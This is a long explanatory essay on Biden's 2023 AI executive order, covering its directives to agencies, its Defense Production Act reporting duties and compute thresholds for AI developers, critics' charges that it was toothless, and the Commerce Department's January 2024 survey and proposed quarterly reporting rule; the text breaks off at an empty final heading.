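# Was Biden's 2023 AI Executive Order Toothless? Its Directives to Agencies and Its Duties for Companies

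## The order and the critics who called it weak

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main attempt to govern artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It was nearly 20,000 words long, and most of it instructed federal agencies to study AI, write standards for it, or change how they used it. A much shorter part required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

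Critics called the order weak from the day Biden signed it. The common complaint was that it gave tasks to civil servants but required nothing of AI companies beyond that one duty to report. The best-known word for this, "toothless", appeared that day in a statement by a campaigner, who used it conditionally. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what a president can order without Congress.

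### What a president can order alone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. A later president can generally revoke it. A House committee observed in 1957 that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", and this description is still widely accepted, according to a separate Congressional Research Service report also titled *Executive Orders*.

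A president can therefore put a duty on a private company only if an existing statute allows it, and Biden's lawyers found two that did.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical* recounts. The law is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, but the AI order relied on the lesser-known section 705. That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand information, reports and sworn testimony from "any person" when needed to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Under section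 706, the government can also ask a court to order compliance. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large AI developer, so the court order is probably the more serious threat. Section 705 does not let the government keep a product off the market.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the government regulate or block certain foreign transactions once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The order used the act to cover companies that rent computing power to customers overseas.

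Independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were outside this chain of command. Congress set them up at a distance from the president, and the order "encouraged" them to act, while it instructed ordinary departments. Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* missed this difference and reported that the order directed these agencies to draw up regulations. Two contributors to Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of comments from the think tank's scholars, noted the weaker verb. The distinction matters because the FTC and the Bureau are among the agencies that can sue companies over fraud and unfair treatment of consumers.

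### From the Blueprint to the order

The White House acted alone because Congress had not passed a general AI law and was not close to doing so. IBJ's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet* described attempts at comprehensive legislation as still "in their infancy" when Biden signed the order. Wake Up To Politics' *How Washington is taking on AI* reports that Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, had begun drafting an order after a technology bill collapsed in Congress the year before.

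Two earlier White House steps on AI were not binding. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* describes it as a framework of five principles, including privacy, protection against biased algorithms and a right to human oversight. On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary promises about safety, security and transparency. The Washington Times (2023) listed the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

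Much of what the order's natural supporters had requested was itself a set of directives to agencies. In April 2023 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for an executive order, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023). It wanted federal agencies and their contractors to check every AI tool they deployed against a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint inside the White House, backed the call. In October Senator Edward Markey led 16 Democrats in asking Biden to turn the "non-binding" Blueprint into federal policy, according to The Washington Times (2023).

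### What the White House promised

Biden described a much stricter duty at the signing. He said he was invoking the DPA to make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them. Taken literally, this describes a licensing system like the one for new medicines, which keeps products off the market until they have proof. In his next sentence, recorded in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he used the word "prove" again but described a lighter duty to disclose. Companies must tell the government about the large systems they are developing and share "rigorous independent test results", a duty they can meet even if the results are bad.

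The next day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a duty that went beyond disclosure. She told CNBC that companies would have to reveal their safety precautions "and to allow us to judge whether that's enough", and added, "we plan to hold these companies accountable" (quoted in Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, TIME).

Some supporters read the order as requiring companies to test their systems. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023) praised its "premarket testing requirements". Biden was more careful about the limits of his power than his "prove" line suggests. In the same speech, he called the order "bold action" and then said, "we still need Congress to act."

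### The civil rights and digital rights groups

Caitlin Seeley George, managing director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2023), used the word "toothless" in a statement on the day Biden signed the order. She called it "a positive step" for the administration to acknowledge AI's harms and direct agencies to address them, but doubted that the order alone was much progress, since Biden had left the real decisions to the agencies. At best, she said, they would take every action the order made available, and the FTC would speed up its existing work against abuses of AI. At worst, they would "do the bare minimum, a choice that would render this Executive Order toothless". This was a forecast that can only be tested against what the agencies later did. Roll Call and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, both reprinted the line, including its condition.

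Seeley George unconditionally criticized the order's provisions on policing. They mainly called for agency reports, which, she wrote, "are miles away from the specific, strong regulatory directives" that police use of AI needed. She also wanted outright bans on AI decisions in hiring, sentencing and military action.

Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, was harsher. In a statement from S.T.O.P. (2023), he called many of the proposals "regulatory theater, allowing abusive AI to stay on the market". He thought facial recognition needed a ban and that guidelines for it would do no good, however faithfully agencies wrote them. He also wanted courts to shift the burden of proof onto defendants when people sue over harm from AI, a change a president cannot make by executive order.

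Most of the larger civil rights organizations praised the order and asked for more. Maya Wiley, in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), called it "a real step forward" and urged Congress to pass comprehensive civil rights legislation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called it "a critical step" but faulted its treatment of facial recognition and other police tools. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate and an ally of the president, also said that "executive orders are limited". The White House did not dispute the critics' view that legislation was needed.

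Seeley George's worst case had precedents. In Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had tracked earlier executive orders on AI, said agencies had verifiably carried out less than half of the actions those orders required. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that only one department had adopted AI policy in line with Trump's 2019 order, for lack of support from senior officials. He expected Biden's order to fare better because the president's own office was behind it. But he told Roll Call that NIST would need to double its team of AI experts to 40 and find about $10 million just to set up a planned safety institute.

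### The complaint about companies

Other critics focused more on what the government could demand of AI developers than on what agencies would do. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* called the approach "more carrot than stick" and said the order depended largely on the goodwill of technology companies. The order did not create a licensing regime for the most advanced models, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had endorsed one, and it did not ban the riskiest uses. Axios considered the testing provisions the order's most stringent part, but noted that it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked the results.

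Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the same point in Henshall's article. She said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the tests. She still defended the reporting duty, because she thought companies building systems they believed might be dangerous should at least keep the government informed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expected the government to step in after such a report, perhaps by ordering a dangerous model deleted, because the DPA's powers are broad. But Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought that use of the Act would be "a stretch" and described even the disclosure rule as "very aggressive". None of them cited a passage in the order on what would happen after a failed test.

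In a DC Journal op-ed, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, made the most detailed case that the order was weak. He argued that developers had to report the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system) but did not have to run any, which directly contradicts Accountable Tech's reading. Companies also had to report their safety measures, but the order set no minimum standard for them. Cloud providers had to report foreign use of their computers, but the order provided no way to block it. Green-Lowe found the instructions to agencies just as weak, since they often told an agency to "consider initiating a rulemaking" or asked for a survey instead of action. His one exception was synthetic DNA, because laboratories could lose federal research money under the order if they bought from suppliers without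 proper screening. He wanted the administration to find similar leverage elsewhere.

Popular commentary dropped most of this detail. Kevin Drum, on the blog Jabberwocking, found "basically one item of any importance", the safety tests, and summarized the rest as a list of verbs followed by "blah, blah, blah". He described the testing as mandatory, which Green-Lowe's reading again contradicts, and admitted he had read only the White House fact sheet. The passage he quoted from it promised that the measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". The Dominion Post (2023), a West Virginia newspaper, wrote in a 1 November editorial that the order could issue directives to federal agencies "but not directly to private entities". Within a few days, commentators had made two versions of the claim, one with an exception for the reporting duty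 and one without.

### What the scholars argued

Few scholars put it that strongly. The two who came closest both wrote for Brookings. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called the use of the DPA the order's most consequential feature. He wrote that "the president's mandatory authority runs dry" beyond that, the rules for the government's own use of AI, and a call on regulators to apply existing law. Mark MacCarthy found "pretty slim pickings" in new requirements on companies outside national security. For instance, the watermarking standards that the Commerce Department was to develop would apply only to government agencies and be voluntary for private firms.

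Wheeler and MacCarthy disagreed about who was to blame for the order's weakness. Wheeler praised the White House for going as far as existing authority allowed and held Congress responsible for the rest. MacCarthy thought the order did "not push the legal envelope" outside national security, and he faulted the administration for failing to identify the new powers it needed, except on children's privacy.

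Law professors in the press were gentler. Tim Wu of Columbia, in a New York Times essay of 7 November reprinted in the Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023), wrote approvingly that most of what the order suggested was "a framework for future action". He feared that premature rules against speculative dangers could entrench the largest firms, and he asked Congress to legislate against present harms such as impersonation. In Scientific American, Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms, while Gary Marchant of Arizona State expected the order to have "a trickle-down effect", because companies that sell AI to the government would build its requirements into their products for everyone. Every expert the magazine consulted called the order a meaningful step forward. Other commentators, including the trade group NetChoice, complained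 that it went too far.

### Three claims inside one word

These critics were making separate complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

One criticism was that the order put no legal duties on companies. The Dominion Post said this without qualification, while Drum and MacCarthy allowed an exception for safety reporting. The text of the order and the statutes behind it can settle the question.

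A separate claim is that the government could not enforce whatever duties existed. Section 705 penalizes companies that refuse to report, and according to MacCarthy, an administration official had warned that the Justice Department was ready to go to court. Those penalties do not answer Toner's question, which was about a company that reports a dangerous model. The relevant evidence is how the Commerce Department used its compulsory powers.

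The broadest claim is that the order changed nothing, which Seeley George feared would happen if agencies did the bare minimum. This does not follow from the other two claims. Agencies could have written binding rules of their own or, as Marchant expected, changed what companies built by changing what the government bought. A fully enforceable duty might also have had no effect if no company ever met the threshold for it. Whether the order changed anything can be judged only by what agencies and companies did after October 2023.

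## What the text required, and of whom

Whether the order put legal duties on companies depends on whom each clause addresses and how strong its verb is. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has 13 sections and directs nearly all its commands at federal officials or agencies.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order, all of them on federal bodies. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) put the number at "more than 100 specific actions". The counts probably differ because one divided clauses with several parts more finely than the other. Both found that the work fell to more than 50 federal entities.

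Offices directly under the president had 25 of the 150 requirements Stanford counted, and the Commerce Department had 24. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and manage, led 12 of the 25. The largest subject was the government's own staffing, with 21 requirements about hiring and keeping AI specialists. The tasks included studies, guidelines, task forces and, in some cases, rulemaking. Stanford HAI cautioned that they also varied greatly in scale. The order created the reporting duty for AI developers, but it also required officials to compile a library of job descriptions for data scientists.

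About 72 percent of the requirements had a deadline, usually within a year, and 42 had none. Stanford's earlier research had found that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them. In the safety section, 90 percent of the requirements had deadlines, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. Agencies could therefore more easily neglect the clauses that mattered most to the civil rights groups.

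### Shall, shall consider, is encouraged to

The strongest verb in the order is "shall". Section 7.3(a), for example, says that within 365 days the Secretary of Labor "shall publish guidance for Federal contractors" on discrimination in hiring with AI. The Secretary had to publish the guidance, but it would have given contractors no new legal duty, because guidance is only an agency's advice or its reading of existing law.

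Many of the firm instructions called for studies that might lead to regulation later. Section 4.4(a) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating AI models that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the order was a "big lead-in to regulation" because it would collect so much information.

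"Shall consider" is much weaker. Under section 4.5(d), the council that writes the government's purchasing rules "shall", as appropriate, "consider amending" them to reflect new guidance on labeling AI-generated content. The council could comply by discussing the idea and rejecting it. Green-Lowe makes a similar complaint about agencies told to "consider initiating a rulemaking", but his example is less damaging than it sounds. That exact phrase occurs three times in the order, always about immigration matters such as visa renewals for foreign researchers and never about rules for AI companies.

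The phrase "is encouraged to" is weaker still. In one sentence of Section 7.3(c), on software that screens tenants, the housing secretary "shall" issue guidance, while the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do the same.

The verb changes because section 3(a) excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency". The order's directives to "agencies" therefore do not apply to the regulators on the statutory list in the U.S. Code (2016), which include the Federal Reserve, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the FTC.

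The order's clause on the FTC did not require the agency to do anything. Section 5.3(a) says that the Commission is "encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers over competition and consumer protection. Roll Call missed this, and so did *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a section-by-section summary for the legal site Lawfare. The summary says that the order "specifically instructs" the FTC to use its rulemaking authority.

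### What developers and computer owners had to report

Critics who called the order toothless usually made an exception for section 4.2(a). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from two groups under the Defense Production Act.

One group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The section's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,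 finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards for users.

These companies had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- **Training.** They had to report current and planned work on such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
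- **Model weights.** These are the parameters of a finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies had to report who owned and held the weights and how they guarded them.
- **Red-team results.** Companies had to report how a model performed in tests based on guidance from NIST, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST had 270 days to write its testing guidance. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" for four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

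This wording largely settles the disagreement between Green-Lowe and Accountable Tech over whether the order made testing compulsory. A company that had run no tests had no results to report, and the clause did not require it to run any. The law firm Covington nevertheless advised clients that the order "requires red-teaming". The best support for Covington's reading is the part that would apply once NIST had published its guidance, because it presupposes that relevant tests exist. But the order directed NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to test, and did not oblige developers to follow them.

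The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", meaning a large set of connected machines in one place. Individuals and organizations of any type had to report such a cluster, along with its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model of their own.

### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters were subject to the reporting requirements, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to identify sufficiently dangerous models. The order therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which Scharre called a "crude proxy" for what a model can do.

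The order measured models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A computing cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, equates that speed with around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the chip's peak rating.

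It is easy to confuse a total with a speed. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported the model threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which would be a million times the speed of a reportable cluster. The correct relation between the two figures is

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could thus train a model up to the general threshold in under two weeks, running at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of that speed, for example, the job would take about 29 days. Reaching the biological threshold at full speed would take less than 17 minutes.

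No general-purpose model known in October 2023 had crossed the order's computing threshold. Henshall cited an estimate by the research organization Epoch that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of that much computing. Morrison Foerster calculated that GPT-3, released in 2020, had used about 1/318 of it. According to CIO Dive, a senior administration official said that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed at the next generation.

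There was one exception among biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained between January and June 2023 with about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold. But its developers were at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, so it is doubtful that the US could have required them to report it. More than a dozen other biological models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

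The biological threshold also had a gap, because it covered only models trained *primarily* on biological data. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could train a large language model with 10^25 operations, include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data, and still not have to report it under either threshold. Such a model might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller, purely biological model that developers did have to report.

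The drafting was loose in other places too. Morrison Foerster noticed that the thresholds do not mention dual-use foundation models, although the reports are required only for those models. The firm suggested that this was probably because any model above a threshold fits the definition. That is plausible for general-purpose models but harder to accept for a protein model, which has not learned from "broad data" and may have few uses outside biology.

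The reporting duty covers planned training, but the interim threshold applies to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a company would have no reportable model until it had finished training, which would defeat the purpose of asking for plans. The sensible reading is that a company had to report if it planned to exceed the threshold.

If the general threshold had covered only finished, public models, it might never have applied to anyone. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. With plans included, the threshold could apply to any company preparing a model that large while the order was in force.

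A fixed threshold also gave companies a reason to stay just below it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, especially those unwilling to share sensitive information. It compared them to Nvidia, which had designed chips to fall just under an export limit.

### Reports, but no license

Even section 4.2(a) reaches companies only through the Secretary of Commerce, who "shall require" them to report. Morrison Foerster described the order as "placing direct obligations on private actors", which is right about the intended effect, but companies had no duty to report until Commerce required it.

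That step was short. Section 705 of the DPA allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so Commerce did not need to write a new regulation for every inquiry. With interim thresholds in place, it also did not have to settle a permanent definition first. The statute does require officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

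The statute also bars the government from publishing a company's answers if the company asks for confidentiality, unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defense. The public might therefore learn nothing from the reports companies make to officials.

The legal basis for using the Defense Production Act was somewhat uncertain. Covington noted that the order cites the Act as a whole without naming a provision, and considered section 705 the most relevant. Morrison Foerster left open whether the disclosures fell within the Act's definition of "national defense". That definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, which is probably why section 4.2(a) mentions critical infrastructure.

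The clause did not require developers to get a license to train a model or approval to release one. It also set no safety standard that models had to meet, despite Biden's remark that companies would have to "prove" their systems safe. Developers had to describe their measures for meeting "safety objectives", which the order did not specify.

### The other clauses aimed at companies

On the day Biden signed the order, the DPA duties were almost the only ones that bound private developers. Four other parts of the order were also meant to change what private parties did, but each needed more intermediate steps than the DPA clause, and some were aimed at businesses that do not develop AI.

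**Cloud computing.** Sections 4.2(c) to (e) rest on IEEPA and concern infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test combined both general figures, covering models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

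The Secretary had 180 days to propose further rules on identity checks. These would require American providers to make their foreign resellers verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Covington compared this to a "know-your-customer program", the type of check banks carry out.

Green-Lowe was not quite correct that the order offered no way to block foreign use. Under the proposed regulations, a provider would have to stop a foreign reseller from offering its services if the reseller refused to report training runs. But this requirement would not stop training that the reseller reported honestly.

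In a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden wrote that these clauses "impose additional record-keeping and reporting requirements". But they only required Commerce to *propose* regulations. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment and binds nobody until the agency issues a final version. Section 4.2(e) authorized Commerce to issue final rules but set no deadline. Covington pointed out that a 2021 order had already asked for substantively similar rules, and Commerce had published only an advance notice.

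**Critical infrastructure.** Section 4.3(a) covers the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, transport and banking. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's AI risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of these systems. The president's national security adviser and the head of OMB then had 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof".

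"Mandate" is the strongest word the order uses about private conduct outside section 4.2. Dougall and Ostrowski, who made the FTC clause sound firmer than it was, weakened the clause containing it by writing that agencies would only "consider mandating" the guidelines. The order uses that softer language only for independent regulators, which it encourages to consider whether to act.

Even so, a power company would have had no new duty until a regulator with authority over it adopted a rule or took some other binding step. If Homeland Security used its full 180 days, the 240-day period for taking steps toward a mandate would end on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order. The order set no deadline for the mandate itself.

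Section 4.4(b) covers companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order, because AI might make dangerous ones easier to design. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" these companies to screen their orders and customers. Within another 180 days, every agency that funds life-sciences research had to make it "a requirement of funding" that researchers buy only from suppliers that follow the framework.

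Suppliers could ignore the framework without breaking any law, but they would lose customers who depended on federal grants. Laboratories with only private funding could still buy from any supplier. The condition could take effect only after the science office finished the framework and each funding agency changed its terms. It was real but indirect leverage over a private industry, as Green-Lowe recognized, though the industry was biotechnology and not AI.

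Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, the guidance had to include "required minimum risk-management practices", such as checking for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. These duties fell on the agencies. The order called only for "recommendations" on applying the same practices to AI that agencies buy.

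Section 10.1(d)(ii) was firmer. Within 180 days of issuing the guidance, OMB had to develop "an initial means to ensure" that contracts for AI matched it. A company would take on a duty only if it signed a contract in which an agency had included one, and it could refuse to sign. Marchant's "trickle-down effect" therefore depended on how much companies wanted to sell to the government. The clause did not cover national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum.

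### The limits in section 13

Section 13(b) makes the whole order subject to applicable law and to "the availability of appropriations". Biden could not give agencies money that Congress had not provided, and an agency without funds or staff could cite that clause to excuse a delay.

Section 13(c), a standard clause in executive orders, says that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government, its officials "or any other person". A civil rights group therefore could not use the order to sue an agency that missed a deadline, and someone harmed by an AI system could not use it to sue the developer, even if the developer had failed to file a required report.

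The executive branch was responsible for keeping its own agencies on schedule. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to do this, chaired by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. For companies, section 13 left the government's powers under the DPA and IEEPA intact, and only the government could use them, at officials' discretion.

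## How the compulsory reporting was carried out

The Commerce Department first used the order's compulsory power on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls sensitive exports and surveys industries that supply the military, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey is the only demand for information that BIS is known to have made of AI companies under section 4.2(a).

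### The survey of January 2024

Officials released little about the survey at the time. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had mentioned it at a Stanford event. She said companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power and about their safety testing. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that officials had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report, but it did not mention a survey. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), connected the announcement to the survey only in September, after BIS described the survey in a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official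 journal.

BIS wrote there that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", so the questions presumably covered training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests. BIS said the survey went to model developers. Its account does not mention companies that owned large computing clusters but built no models, although the order covered them too.

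At least some companies replied, because BIS excused those that had "completed the survey" from repeating their answers in later reports. BIS mentioned no refusals, but it did not name the recipients or say how many there were. Neither its notice nor the accompanying press release contains any findings. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose information. These companies are likely recipients, but BIS did not confirm that they received the survey.

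The replies may also have been hard to compare. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, told BIS that developers could calculate training compute in several ways. It said that members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, had agreed on principles for calculating it only after the survey went out. In January, two companies could therefore have reported different compute totals for identical training runs.

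The survey's larger limitation was that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent it only once. Biden had told Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis", and the White House announced in January that developers "now must share this information", which sounds like a standing duty. But in its September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey".

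### The quarterly reports BIS proposed

BIS proposed a standing duty on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. As the law firm Skadden (2024) explained, the proposal would have added periodic AI reports to the regulations BIS already used for its industry surveys. The process had several steps:

1. A company would email BIS each quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, if it had carried out a reportable activity that quarter or planned one in the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
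2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time.
5. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had something to report.

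One large training run would therefore have tied a company to the system for nearly two years.

The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS reserved the right to ask about others. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, considered this open-ended power one of the most important features of the proposal in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). He also described the burden on companies as little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. This understates the burden, since answering BIS's questions was the substantial part of it.

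BIS promised to keep everything companies submitted confidential under section 705. This protected trade secrets and details of security measures, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether a developer's tests had found anything alarming or whether officials had responded.

### Revised thresholds and a short list of companies

BIS kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run but fixed some of the order's loose drafting. The notice duty would apply to "any AI model training run" above that figure, so a company could not avoid giving notice by arguing that its model was not a dual-use foundation model. The duty would also cover runs planned within six months, whereas the order's phrase "was trained", read literally, covered only finished models.

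BIS also proposed that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third should count as two operations. AI chips spend most of their time on this step, so a company that counted it as one operation would have halved its total and might have fallen below the threshold.

For computing clusters, BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that companies should calculate operations per second "without sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and raises a chip's advertised performance. Both changes narrowed the definition, but BIS widened it by removing the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, which the order had covered, out of the proposal. It said it would cover them in a separate survey, at the lower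 threshold of 10^23 operations, but gave no date.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is strangely wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. BIS may have wanted to avoid revealing the confidential replies, or it may have been unsure which plans would go ahead. It acknowledged that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". Most of what developers had to report in 2024 would therefore have been about models they had not yet finished.

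The notice also gives the fullest official answer to Helen Toner's question about what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. BIS wrote that the information would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, how far the defense industry could rely on them, and whether investment was needed to counter dangerous abilities. It also mentioned ensuring "adequate safeguards" against theft or misuse. A developer would have had to report alarming results, but nothing in the proposed regulation would have let BIS delay the model's release or order changes to it.

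### The price of refusing

The proposed rule set no penalties of its own and relied on those in the DPA, which already applied to the January survey. The DPA allows a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can also seek a court order.

The fine is small even compared with the cost of complying. BIS estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies split that work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which would cost more than one maximum fine at any labor cost above $30 an hour. Prison is a more serious threat to the executives responsible for a refusal, and a company that defied a court order would risk further penalties for contempt. These penalties made the duty enforceable, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the refusal was willful, and a company could challenge in court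 the government's authority to require the reports.

BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under the Office of Management and Budget control number it already held for industry surveys. This removed one technical defense for companies that didn't report, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody can be punished for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number.

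### What the companies asked for

None of the leading AI developers that commented on the proposal objected to mandatory reporting as such, according to Bullock, who reviewed their submissions in October 2024. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, give companies more time to answer, adjust some definitions and store the information securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

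OpenAI's request would have mattered more than a change in the timetable, because it would have restricted the open-ended questioning that Bullock valued. Still, both companies accepted the duty to report and were negotiating its terms. Bullock thought this unsurprising, since the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Those promises made the rule easier for them to accept, but they also suggest that the rule might have had only a modest immediate effect on what the companies disclosed. The main difference from the voluntary promises was that BIS, not the company, would choose the questions and deadlines.

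The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, saw too little justification for quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reporting requirements and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly, which would have settled the argument over whether the DPA allowed them. The center was led by Jason Green-Lowe, who had argued in detail that the order was weak.

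### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

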